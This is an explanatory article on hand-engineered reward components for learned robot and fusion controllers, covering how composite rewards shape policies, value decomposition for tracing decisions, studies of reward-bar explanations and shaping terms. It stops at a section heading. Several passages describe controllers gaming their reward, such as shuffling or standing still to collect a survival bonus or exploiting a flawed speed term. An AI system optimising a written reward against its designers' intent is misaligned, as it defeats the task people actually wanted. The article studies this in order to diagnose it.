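# Hand-engineered reward components for learned controllers: interpretability, debugging cost and limits

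## The parts of a hand-written reward and how a controller learns from them

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and after each one receives a number that grades the result. Over millions of attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. The formula that produces these numbers is called the reward function. For robots, vehicles and game-playing programs, engineers often write it by hand as a sum of named terms, such as points for moving at the requested speed, a deduction for wasted energy and a large deduction for falling over.

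Hand-written rewards are attractive because their terms have names. An engineer can read the formula, see which behaviour it favours, and change one term while leaving the others alone. But training maximises the formula as written, and a formula with twenty terms can have a higher-scoring solution than the one its writers intended. They usually discover this after training, when they watch the controller, adjust a weight and train again.

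### From reward to policy

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned walking controller for TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs 100 kg. The controller takes 47 numbers as input, including the tilt of the body, the angle and speed of each leg joint, and the walking velocity an operator requested. It outputs 12 numbers, one for each leg joint, 125 times a second. The policy, which is the rule that maps inputs to outputs, is a neural network in this case. Before training, its outputs are arbitrary, so the robot falls over.

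A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through and actions it takes in one run of the controller. It ends when the robot falls or time runs out. *Booster Lab* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid called Booster T1 by running 4,096 simulated copies of it side by side. Each trajectory lasted up to 20 seconds, or 1,000 decisions.

Every decision brings a reward, and the sum of the rewards over a trajectory is the return. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

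r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) uses that value for a controller that acts every millisecond, and describes its effective horizon as 100 milliseconds. On a robot that makes 125 decisions a second, the same factor would give a horizon of 0.8 seconds, and a fall two seconds away would weigh about a twelfth as much as a fall now. The discount factor is therefore part of the specification, although it is not one of the named terms.

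Learning from the return alone is slow because one number at the end of a trajectory reveals little about which of a thousand decisions were good. Most algorithms therefore also learn a value function, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues define in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* as an estimate of the reward to expect after visiting a given state. Suppose the value function predicts 40 from the robot's present posture, and the robot takes a longer step than usual and collects 46. The algorithm then makes longer steps more likely in similar postures. If the robot had collected 31, the algorithm would have made them less likely. Engineers call the network that makes these predictions the critic. Cha and colleagues give their critic information that the policy lacks, such as the robot's true velocity and the shape of the terrain, which a simulator can supply exactly.

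Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that the controller does not compute the reward in deployment. The written terms describe what training optimised, but the finished policy contains no copy of them, so engineers have to establish separately how well the formula explains the controller's behaviour.

### The composite reward and the task metric

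A hand-written reward usually has the form

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

Each Rᵢ is a reward component, such as the squared torque in the motors. Each wᵢ is its component weight, and R is the composite reward, the only number the learning algorithm needs. The simulated walker that Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a simple reward that combines survival, forward movement and a penalty for control effort. Rewards for real humanoids have more components. Cha and colleagues list 21 and Chen and colleagues 19, while *Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains walking policies for robots of many different builds, uses 23, of which 19 are penalties. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write the reward code, and notes that most of the resulting programs are also weighted sums.

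A weight alone doesn't show how much a component matters, because components are measured on different scales. A weight of 0.001 on energy may matter more than a weight of 1 on posture if the energy figure runs into the thousands. The sign of a weight can also mislead. For several penalties, including the one on hard landings, Cha and colleagues print a minus sign in both the formula and the weight. Taken literally, the two signs would cancel and reward the robot for landing hard, but their text makes clear that they mean a deduction.

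Adding up the weights can still be useful when the components have known maximums. In the table from Cha and colleagues, the three terms for following the operator's velocity command can contribute at most 4.6 per step, while ten terms for the quality of the motion can contribute up to 7.9, so most of the available positive reward is for how the robot moves. A robot that stood upright and still could earn up to 5.6 per step from the terms for height, orientation, roll and smoothness, even if the command was to walk forward.

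Designers judge the finished policy by the task metric, which is a different quantity from the reward. Cha and colleagues compare policies by the error between requested and actual velocity, in metres per second. Adishchev and colleagues used a reward with many components to train a controller for a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnets. But they counted a test as a success if the plasma reached one particular configuration, which it did in 876 of 1,024 tests.

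Training directly on the task metric often fails. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a trade-off: a reward of 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise matches the designer's intent well, but a beginner policy never earns it and so learns nothing. Extra terms that give credit for partial progress speed up learning but may pull the policy away from what the designer intended. A component added to guide learning rather than to measure a desired outcome is called a shaping term.

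Some rewards have no hand-written terms. A learned reward is a function, often a neural network, that a program fits to evidence from people, such as demonstrations, example goals or judgements about which of two trajectories is better. Like a hand-written reward, it produces a number at each step, but its parameters have no names an engineer could read.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the choice of a reward a precise statement. They start from a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The best reward is the one under which the agent, after learning from it, achieves the highest expected fitness. *MLREF* (2026), which applies language models to the problem, writes this compactly as

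R* = argmax F(π_R)

where π_R is the policy that training produces from reward R, and F is the task metric. In this definition nothing requires R to resemble F. A reward counts as good because of the policy that comes out of it, and that depends on the learning algorithm and the environment as much as on the formula. *STRIDE* (2025), which automates reward writing for humanoid walking, spells out the practical consequence: the designer can only query F by evaluating a policy.

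Singh and colleagues showed that the best reward can be very different from the obvious one. Their agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not itself raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning a number to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and let agents learn under them for 75,000 steps. Rewards based only on hunger did comparatively badly. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalised thirst. The benefit peaked at a penalty of just 0.04, with a hungry agent receiving −0.05 if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Under larger thirst penalties, agents avoided thirst but ate too seldom.

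That experiment could use exhaustive search because it had only four numbers to set and its simulation needed little computing power. Trying just three values for each of 21 weights would take more than ten billion training runs. Engineers therefore start from a table that worked on a similar robot and adjust it by judgement, which is one reason humanoid reward tables look so alike.

### What the terms measure and why engineers add them

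**Command tracking** is the component closest to the task itself. It compares the robot's velocity with the velocity the operator requested, usually with separate terms for forward, sideways and turning motion. *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) adds a term for the error accumulated over time, so a robot that always walks slightly too slowly is penalized more than one whose errors cancel out. When the task is to copy a recorded movement, the terms compare the robot's body parts with the recording. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) has separate components for their position, rotation and velocity.

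**Survival terms** give the robot a constant bonus for every step it stays up. Early in training, a robot that cannot yet follow a command collects mostly penalties. If the reward per step is negative, a short trajectory has a higher return than a long one, so the best policy available is to fall over at once. The bonus removes that incentive. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* uses a bonus of 1. *HLO-AMP* (2026), a controller for humanoids that walk and handle objects, uses 5, with the stated purpose of "discouraging early termination".

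Other teams deduct a lump sum when the robot falls. Both Chen and colleagues and *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) set the weight at −200. In the table from Chen and colleagues, perfect velocity tracking earns 9 per step, so the deduction equals about 22 steps, or less than half a second of good walking. The greater deterrent is the reward the robot misses after the fall, which could amount to 900 in tracking reward at a discount factor of 0.99. The rule that ends a trajectory therefore works like a reward term, although no table lists it as one.

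**Posture terms** limit how the robot walks. Because a humanoid has so many joints, many lopsided or unstable gaits can satisfy the same velocity command, as Cha and colleagues note. They therefore reward the robot for keeping its body 0.92 m above the ground, staying level, loading both feet symmetrically and placing its feet near points computed by a simple stepping rule. A policy they trained without that foot reference moved jerkily and balanced poorly, especially when walking sideways. These terms encode the engineers' idea of what walking looks like, so they would penalise an unfamiliar gait even if it worked better.

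**Contact terms** protect the hardware and keep the feet planted. Jia, Song and colleagues (2026) present *ECHO*, a system that turns written instructions into humanoid motion. They report that training on movement tracking alone often leads to destructive forces, because such a reward doesn't distinguish a soft landing from a hard one. They added a penalty on the foot's downward speed at contact. Cha and colleagues penalise foot forces above 1,100 newtons at landing. A 100 kg robot balancing on one leg already puts about 980 newtons on that foot, so the limit allows little more than ordinary stepping. *HLO-AMP* sets its limit at 6,000 newtons on any part of the body. *Mind Your Steps* (2026), among others, penalises foot movement during ground contact to prevent slipping.

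**Energy terms** come in two versions, and Chen and colleagues include both. One penalizes mechanical power, which is the torque in each joint multiplied by the joint's speed. The other penalizes the square of the torque. A robot holding a deep squat does no mechanical work because its joints aren't moving, so the power term doesn't penalize it. But its motors still strain and heat up, and the torque term accounts for this.

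**Smoothness terms** penalise the difference between one action and the next. A policy can send commands that flip back and forth at every step. A simulated motor follows them, but a real motor cannot, and may shake the robot or overheat. Cha and colleagues group smoothness with energy and impact, and say the whole group is meant to ease the transfer from simulation to the real machine. The weight on the smoothness term is 0.001 in their table, 0.1 in Chen and colleagues' table and 3 in *Mind Your Steps*, but comparing these values means little because the teams scale their actions differently.

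### Kernels, thresholds and weights that grow

The same measurement can enter the reward in several mathematical forms, and the form affects learning as much as the weight does. Tracking terms mostly use an exponential kernel:

Rᵢ = exp(−error² / σ)

The result is 1 when the error is zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows, so the term can contribute at most its weight. The constant σ (sigma) sets how quickly the result falls. Cha and colleagues use σ = 0.15 for forward velocity. An error of 0.1 m/s then leaves 94 per cent of the reward, 0.5 m/s leaves 19 per cent, and 1 m/s leaves about 0.1 per cent. Near 1 m/s the curve is almost flat, so a slight improvement in the policy barely changes its reward. A larger σ makes the reward respond more to improvements early in training, when errors are large, but it also tolerates larger errors later.

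Threshold penalties stay at zero until a quantity crosses a limit. For a foot close to the ground, Cha and colleagues use max(0, speed − 1.5 m/s), so a foot descending at 1.4 m/s receives no penalty and one descending at 2 m/s receives a penalty of 0.5 before weighting. This form suits hard physical limits because it does not constrain the policy below the limit. Some designers also cap the penalty. Chen and colleagues penalize foot force above 500 newtons but stop increasing the penalty at 900 newtons, so that one violent landing cannot outweigh every other term. However, all landings above 900 newtons then receive the same penalty.

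Plain squared penalties, common for torque and smoothness, have no unpenalized range and no upper limit. They always push the policy toward smaller values, and any movement lowers the reward at least slightly.

Penalties that suit a trained robot can stop an untrained one from moving, so several teams increase them during training. *GeCCo* (2025) trains a controller for legged robots that must touch given points with their feet in sequence. Its multiplier on the contact penalties starts at zero and rises with the difficulty level, which goes up when a robot completes at least 10 stages of the sequence and down when it completes fewer than 5. *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* raises the weight on one arm penalty from 0.01 to 0.5 during training. When the weights change this way, no single reward function explains the policy, because the final weights apply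 only to the last part of training and habits learned under the lower early weights may persist.

### How one added term can reverse a ranking

A small invented example shows how the terms interact. A robot receives, at every step,

reward = speed − 0.1 × effort + b

where b is a survival bonus, and later rewards are not discounted. The robot can walk briskly, but then it falls at step 60. It can also shuffle, or stand still, for the full 100 steps.

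| Behaviour | Speed | Effort | Steps | Return with b = 0 | Return with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1 | 4 | 60 | 36 | 96 |
| Shuffling | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Standing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Without the bonus, walking scores highest and standing scores lowest. With a bonus of 1 per step, shuffling scores highest and walking scores lowest, below even standing. The bonus changes the ranking, although it is the same for every step of every behaviour, because the trajectories differ in length. The robot collects it 100 times by standing but only 60 times by walking.

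An engineer might easily pick a value of b that changes the ranking. Shuffling has a higher return than walking once b exceeds 0.275, and standing does once b exceeds 0.9. Discounting also changes the ranking. At γ = 0.99 and b = 1, the returns are about 72 for walking, 79 for shuffling and 63 for standing, so walking moves back into second place.

Whether the bonus did harm depends on the task metric. If the designers care about distance covered, walking is best, at 60 units compared with 30 for shuffling, and the bonus has led training away from it. If the robot is expensive and a fall would break it, shuffling may be what they wanted.

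### Combining components without a sum

In the example, a 100-point bonus made up for a complete lack of speed. Any weighted sum allows that kind of trade-off, which is unacceptable in some applications. For example, a fusion plasma with exactly the right current but the wrong shape may touch the wall.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a policy to command the 19 magnetic coils of a Swiss research tokamak 10,000 times a second, with targets for the plasma's current, position and shape. They converted the error on each target into a quality score between 0 and 1, then merged the scores with either a geometric mean or a function called a smooth maximum. They chose the settings so that improving the worst score raised the reward most. They also deducted a large amount from the reward if the policy broke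 an operating limit.

Tracey and colleagues, continuing that work, give the smooth maximum explicitly. For scores x₁ to xₙ with weights w₁ to wₙ, it is

R = Σ wᵢ xᵢ exp(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢ exp(αxᵢ)

When α (alpha) is near zero, the function is an ordinary weighted average. As α becomes more negative, low scores dominate, and below about −5 the result is close to the worst score alone, so the function behaves as a smooth minimum despite its name. Adishchev and colleagues adopted the same formula in 2026, with equal weights and α set to −5. They say they did so because a weighted sum lets the policy trade one objective for another.

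Consider two objectives with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Their plain average is 0.6, and raising either score by 0.1 lifts it to 0.65. With α = −5, the combined reward is 0.33. Raising the lower score to 0.4 lifts the combined reward to 0.44, but raising the higher score to 1.0 reduces it slightly, to 0.32, because the formula then gives that score even less weight. This rule therefore strongly rewards a policy for improving its weakest objective and, while the gap is this wide, slightly rewards it for doing worse on its strongest.

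The rule did not remove every trade-off from the 2026 controller. Its plasma starts out against the inner wall and has to detach, which is risky, and a policy could avoid detaching and still earn a good reward. Adishchev and colleagues therefore added a flat bonus of 1 per step, outside the smooth minimum, once the plasma had detached. The policies learned to detach the plasma, but around that moment nearly all of them also stretched it much faster than the targets prescribed, whatever the training settings. The researchers attribute the looser tracking to the size of the bonus, and suggest that the unusual shape may make detachment smoother and more stable.

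The smooth minimum also makes the reward harder to interpret. In a weighted sum, each component adds its own amount regardless of the others, so an engineer can split a return exactly into the contributions of its components. Under the smooth minimum, each component's influence depends on all the others. The score of 0.9 gets about 5 per cent of the weight when the other score is 0.3, and would get half if the two were equal.

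## Tracing a controller's decisions back to reward components

When the reward is a weighted sum of components, engineers can break down a controller's expected future reward by component, as well as the return of a finished run. If they train a separate predictor for each component, they can compare two actions and see, for example, that one should give more speed and the other a lower risk of falling. Researchers call this technique value decomposition.

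### Why a sum of rewards gives a sum of forecasts

The technique relies on a more specific kind of value function than the one described earlier. An action-value function, written Q(s, a), predicts the return if the controller takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The symbol E stands for the average over chance events, such as an uneven floor. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replace each reward r with the weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ and then use two facts. The order of addition doesn't matter, so they can add up all the discounted speed rewards first, then all the energy penalties, and so on. And the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The result is

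Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

Each Qᵢ is the average discounted total of component i before weighting. The components can take any form, including exponential kernels and thresholds, because the proof requires only that the designer adds them up.

Every Qᵢ describes the same policy, the one trained on the composite reward. The energy forecast, for example, is the amount of energy the robot will use while walking at the requested speed, staying upright and doing everything else the reward encourages, rather than the smallest amount it could use.

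### Forecasts that describe different policies

One early and successful system, described in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), did not meet this condition. Its network has one output per reward component. The standard version updates each output as if the agent would maximise that component alone from then on, but the agent chooses the action with the highest summed output.

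The purpose was to speed up learning, since a forecast about one object is easier to learn than one about a whole game. For Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own forecast, which assumed an agent that moves at random. Their program scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. But they acknowledged that the actions with the highest totals when the forecasts are added up are generally not the best ones under the full reward.

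In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues showed how this can mislead anyone who reads the forecasts. They trained a hybrid agent on a small grid with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. In the cell directly below the treasure, the agent repeatedly walked into a wall until the run ended, although one step up would have collected the treasure and ended the run. The gold output predicted the reward an agent would get if it went for the gold next, and the treasure output did the same for the treasure. Walking into the wall kept both possibilities open, so it had a higher total forecast than stepping up, and the same was true one step later.

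Juozapaitis and colleagues avoided the problem with an algorithm that finds the next action with the highest total, then updates every component's forecast as if the agent will take that action. They proved that the forecasts converge to the correct values for the best policy in problems small enough to store every value in a table. They also tested an older method, decomposed SARSA, which uses the action the agent actually takes next during training. Some of those actions are random because the agent is still exploring.

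| Method | Next action used in the update | Policy the forecasts describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture, standard version | The best one for that component alone | A different policy for each component |
| Decomposed SARSA | The one the agent takes while exploring | The training policy, with its random actions |
| Decomposed Q-learning | The one with the highest total | The finished policy |

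### How SAC-D learns one forecast per component

These methods choose from a short list of actions, such as left or right. A robot's motors accept any value within a range, so MacGlashan and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous actions. SAC trains a policy network together with a critic that estimates Q, and it shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. It also adds a small bonus for varied actions, which keeps the policy exploring.

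Their version, SAC-D, works as follows:

1. The critic has one output for each reward component and one more for the exploration bonus.
2. Each output learns from its own component. The algorithm takes a recorded step, adds the reward for component i to the discounted forecast of component i at the next state, and moves Qᵢ towards that sum. The current policy supplies the next action for every component, so all the forecasts describe the same policy.
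3. To improve the policy, the algorithm multiplies the forecasts by their weights, adds them up and uses the total as ordinary SAC would.

A plain implementation of these steps did significantly worse than SAC across eight simulated control tasks, and the researchers needed two changes to close the gap.

A policy that searches for high values tends to find actions that the critic overestimates, so SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. A plain implementation with separate reward components takes the lower estimate for each component. Suppose one critic predicts 10 for speed and −4 for falls, a total of 6, and the other predicts 7 and −2, a total of 5. Taking the lower number for each component gives 7 and −4, a total of 3, which is below both critics' totals. SAC-D instead uses all the predictions from the critic with the lower total, which is 5 in this example.

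The second change addresses conflicts between components. The outputs share most of one network, so an update that improves one forecast can make another worse. The researchers used an existing method, CAGrad, which reweights the updates at each step so that the forecast making the least progress improves as much as possible. This mattered most for Ant, a simulated robot whose runs rarely end early. When one did, the component forecasts were far off, and the large corrections destabilised training.

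With both changes, the average score was slightly above SAC's, although results varied more between runs. Training also took more computing time. On one walking task, SAC completed 174 training steps per second and SAC-D completed 142, but SAC-D with CAGrad completed only 26.

### Why a large forecast may have no influence

The size of a forecast doesn't show how much the component affects the controller's choice. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore define the influence of a component as the change in the policy if the designer removed it. Measuring this exactly would require a second policy, trained without the component. As a shortcut, they compare the directions in which training would push the current action with and without it:

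Iᵢ = λ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

Here ∇ₐ is the slope of a forecast as the action changes, Q₋ᵢ is the total forecast without component i, and λ is a step size. Because Q and Q₋ᵢ differ only by the component's weighted forecast, wᵢQᵢ, the formula reduces to the steepness of that forecast. Dividing this value by its sum over all components gives the component's fractional influence.

In this invented example, a robot applies a torque of 0.5 and could raise it to 0.6. All the weights are 1.

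| Component | Forecast at 0.5 | Forecast at 0.6 | Slope | Fractional influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0% |
| Progress | 6 | 6.8 | 8 | 80% |
| Effort | −2 | −2.2 | −2 | 20% |

Survival makes up 90 of the total reward of 94, but the robot receives it at either torque, so removing it would leave the choice of torque unchanged. Removing progress would change the overall slope from 6 to −2, so training would lower the torque instead of raising it.

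A single reading from the shortcut can mislead because it reflects only how the forecasts slope close to one action. Where the total forecast peaks, the components' slopes sum to zero. If only progress and effort have any slope there, say 5 and −5, the shortcut gives each half the influence, even if one matters much more at other torques. It gives no influence to a component whose own forecast peaks at the chosen action, even if that component is the reason for the choice.

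MacGlashan and colleagues plot the metric over whole runs and over the course of training. In one run of a two-legged walker over rough ground, the progress reward dominated except when the walker was close to falling into a pit and, later, when it was stuck. In the second case, the fall penalty dominated because standing still was better than falling.

### Three faults that the forecasts exposed

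The same researchers used component forecasts to find faults in standard test tasks. One task was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down gently on a pad. After touchdown, the forecast of the landing reward stayed flat when it should have kept changing as the reward drew nearer. The simulator waits many steps before it gives that reward, and the controller's observations don't change during the wait, so the critic could not estimate how close the reward was.

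The researchers added an input that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving. They trained new forecasts on 2,000 recorded runs, with and without this input, and tested them on 200 successful landings. Over the last 25 steps, the input reduced the typical error from 5.6 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the true return from 0.52 to nearly 1. The test did not measure the quality of the landings.

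Another fault was in the forecast for the crash penalty. The penalty can only lower the return, so its forecast should never be positive, but it drifted above and below zero once the craft had learned to land. The researchers capped the learning target at zero and penalised positive outputs, which made the forecasts easier to read but did not improve the policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found the same kind of error in their hybrid agent. They traced it to their optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network, which can produce small positive values early in training that later updates amplify. An engineer who sees only the total would probably miss such an error, because a total can correctly be positive or negative.

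The third fault slowed learning on the rough-ground walking task. An untrained walker falls often and rarely makes progress. Early in training, the fall penalty had the most influence, the forecast for progress was close to zero, and many walkers stood still. The researchers cut the initial weight on the fall penalty to 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten trials, these walkers made significantly more progress in the first 200,000 training steps than walkers trained with a constant weight. The researchers say the weight approached 1 after a million steps, but their published constants would bring it there within ten thousand. SAC-D eventually produced good walkers without the schedule too, so the diagnosis saved training time.

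These cases show that component forecasts can point to a specific cause. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that using them takes less computation than trial and error, but they offer the cases as illustrations and did not measure how many training runs an engineer would save.

### Explaining one choice with few reasons

To explain a single decision, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract each component's forecast for the rejected action from its forecast for the chosen one. They call the list of differences a reward difference explanation. With twenty components, the list is too long to read at a glance, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the differences needed to justify the choice.

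Suppose a walking robot reaches a low obstacle and can step over it or go around it. The forecast for each reward component already includes that component's weight.

| Component | Step over | Go around | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 30 | 22 | +8 |
| Command tracking | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| Posture | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Falling | −9 | −3 | −6 |
| Energy | −10 | −7 | −3 |
| Foot impact | −4 | −3 | −1 |
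| **Total** | **17** | **13** | **+4** |

The robot steps over, and the disadvantages of doing so add up to 10. The minimal explanation includes the largest advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds 10. Progress alone gives 8, but progress and command tracking together give 13. These two are the critical reasons in favour, so the explanation leaves out posture.

The explanation also lists the disadvantages that make both of these reasons necessary. Without command tracking, the smaller of the two, an advantage of 8 would remain. The smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds 8 is falling and energy, which sum to 9. The robot therefore steps over because progress and command tracking together outweigh all the disadvantages combined, while progress alone would not outweigh the extra risk of falling and the extra energy. An engineer who thinks the robot should have gone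 around now knows to examine these four terms.

In Lunar Lander, this method's minimal explanations for decisions close to the pad consisted of shaping terms for low speed and for distance to the pad. The crash and landing rewards had hardly any effect, which is surprising because avoiding a crash should matter most there. Other decisions showed the same pattern. MacGlashan and colleagues later used their influence metric to show that the shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training, and suggested that the agent may rely on them too much.

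### Tests of whether the explanations help people

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found no standard definition of what counts as explaining a learned controller, and no standard way to evaluate explanations. Some of the work it reviewed requires that people understand a decision, and some requires that they can predict the next one. The explanations in the study described next did much better on understanding than on prediction.

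*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. At each decision, the agent had to attack one of four objects, some of them friendly. Participants predicted the target before seeing what the agent did, and at the end they described how the agent worked. One group saw only the game. A second saw the game with bars showing the agent's forecast for each of six reward types, a third saw it with maps of the parts of the screen that most affected the forecasts, and a fourth saw it with both.

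People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars also did significantly better than those who had not (p = 0.012).

The bars also revealed a fault in the agent. It predicted heavy losses from damage to friendly objects, even for many attacks on enemies, although the finished policy attacked friendly objects only when it had no other option. The researchers had trained the agent with decomposed SARSA, so its predictions still reflected the random attacks it made during exploration. Only eight participants noticed that the predicted losses were too high, and all eight had seen the bars.

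People's accuracy in predicting the agent's actions varied widely between decisions, and no group improved with practice. At one decision, everyone who had only the bars guessed wrong. At three others, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, identifies one situation in which the bars helped. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy left, and people who had seen the bars were better at anticipating this, although none of the six reward types referred to tanks. The paper also reports that people who saw bars found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only the maps did.

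In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to identify an agent's priorities. One online study used a simulated highway driver and had 127 participants after screening; another used Pac-Man and had 159. The driving agents differed in how much reward they received for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right. One agent, called Fast and Furious, received 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. Participants had to work out which of two rewards an agent valued more.

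Two groups watched short videos of the agent, either from typical moments or from moments when its choice mattered most. The other two groups saw still images of the same moments with reward bars. In both studies, the groups with bars gave significantly more correct answers, even though they saw less of the action. For Fast and Furious, people who saw bars at the important moments were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people who saw videos of typical moments. But people who saw bars were no more confident in their answers than people who saw videos, so confidence was a poor guide to whether an explanation had worked.

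This result shows that people can read reward bars. It is weaker evidence that the bars describe the agent correctly, because Septon and colleagues trained their agents with the hybrid architecture, in which each component's forecast is based on a different assumed future. In the Pac-Man study, they also used the agents' forecasts, which the bars displayed, to help decide which answers were correct.

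That study does, however, give a clear example of why weights are a poor guide to an agent's priorities. A Pac-Man agent with equal weights earned 1 point for a normal pill and at least 20 for a ghost, but it concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them.

Neither research team tested the engineers who write and tune rewards. Juozapaitis and colleagues designed their tools for such experts, but the evidence that experts benefit comes from the developers' own case studies.

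### Explanations written by language models

Reward bars require a critic with separate outputs, which most existing controllers lack. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explains a controller after ordinary training. A user types a question, and a language model chooses a suitable analysis. If the question is about what the controller would gain from an action, a second model rewrites the reward code to return each component separately. A simulator then runs forward from the action and records the components at every step, and another model explains the resulting graphs in words.

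The researchers tested the system on a standard control problem in which two pumps feed four connected water tanks. The reward penalises errors in two water levels and abrupt changes in the pumps. In one explanation, the system reported that the controller first reduced the error in the second tank and only later reduced both errors together. Users can also ask why the controller doesn't behave more cautiously, or why a simple on-off rule wouldn't be enough. To answer the on-off question, a model writes that controller and the simulator runs it for comparison.

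On 90 test questions, the best model chose the right type of analysis about 97 per cent of the time. That figure does not measure whether the explanations were correct or useful. Kim and colleagues judged a few examples themselves and did not test the system with users. A reward with two tracking errors and one smoothness penalty is also much easier to split into its components than a humanoid's reward with twenty terms.

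The forecasts come from a simulated run, so they don't contain a critic's errors, but they depend on the simulator's accuracy. The method follows earlier work in simulating the most probable future. Such a run would leave out a fall that happens one time in fifty, which a well-trained critic would include in its average.

### What component forecasts cannot tell an engineer

An engineer who has seen the forecasts will often want to change a weight. The linear formula gives the old policy's total under any new set of weights, but the engineer has to retrain to learn how those weights would change the robot's behavior. In the earlier example of a robot that can walk, shuffle or stand, a policy trained without a survival bonus walks. If the engineer adds the bonus, the formula correctly gives the new return for walking, but the engineer can't tell from it that a retrained robot would shuffle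 instead. MacGlashan and colleagues state this limit.

The forecasts also don't show when an outcome will happen. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) that a value function compresses a whole future into one number. In the obstacle example, stepping over had a forecast of −9 for falling. If the penalty for a fall is 200 and the discount factor is 0.99, that number could mean a 4.5 per cent chance of falling at once or a certain fall about 310 steps later, and these call for different remedies. Ruggeri and colleagues propose forecasting outcomes separately for each future time step.

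How well the forecasts explain the controller's decisions also depends on the training algorithm. In SAC-D, the policy follows the critic's forecasts directly. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the link between forecasts and decisions is weaker in algorithms that adjust the policy according to the rewards it collected. The influence metric requires a critic that rates individual actions.

Engineers cannot split rewards in this way if the total reward is not a sum of its components, as with the smooth minimum used for the fusion controllers. A partial split is still possible where Adishchev and colleagues added their bonus for detaching the plasma outside the smooth minimum. A critic could predict that bonus separately and treat the rest of the reward as one component.

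Finally, a component forecast predicts the reward as written, so a policy that exploits a flaw in the speed term will have a high forecast for that term, just like a policy that walks well. Similarly, the Lunar Lander results show that shaping terms drove the agent's decisions, but not whether those terms changed which policy was best.

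## When guidance terms preserve the task and when they change it

The mathematical form of a shaping term determines whether it changes which policy is best. Some terms only help the learner find the policy that is already best under the rest of the reward. Others give a different policy the highest return, so thorough training leads to that policy instead.

### Why success alone is a poor teacher

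An untrained controller rewarded only for success learns nothing until it succeeds by chance. Even then, it has to learn which of several hundred actions mattered, as Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*.

Simulated robot arms trained on tasks such as opening a window or a microwave received a reward of 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position. Runs in which the arm reached the goal early by chance soon produced the best policy. In many other runs the arm never reached the goal, so the return stayed at zero throughout training.

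Designers therefore also reward progress, such as the arm moving closer to the handle. But each of these terms creates its own incentive, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns.

### A bonus for going back and forth

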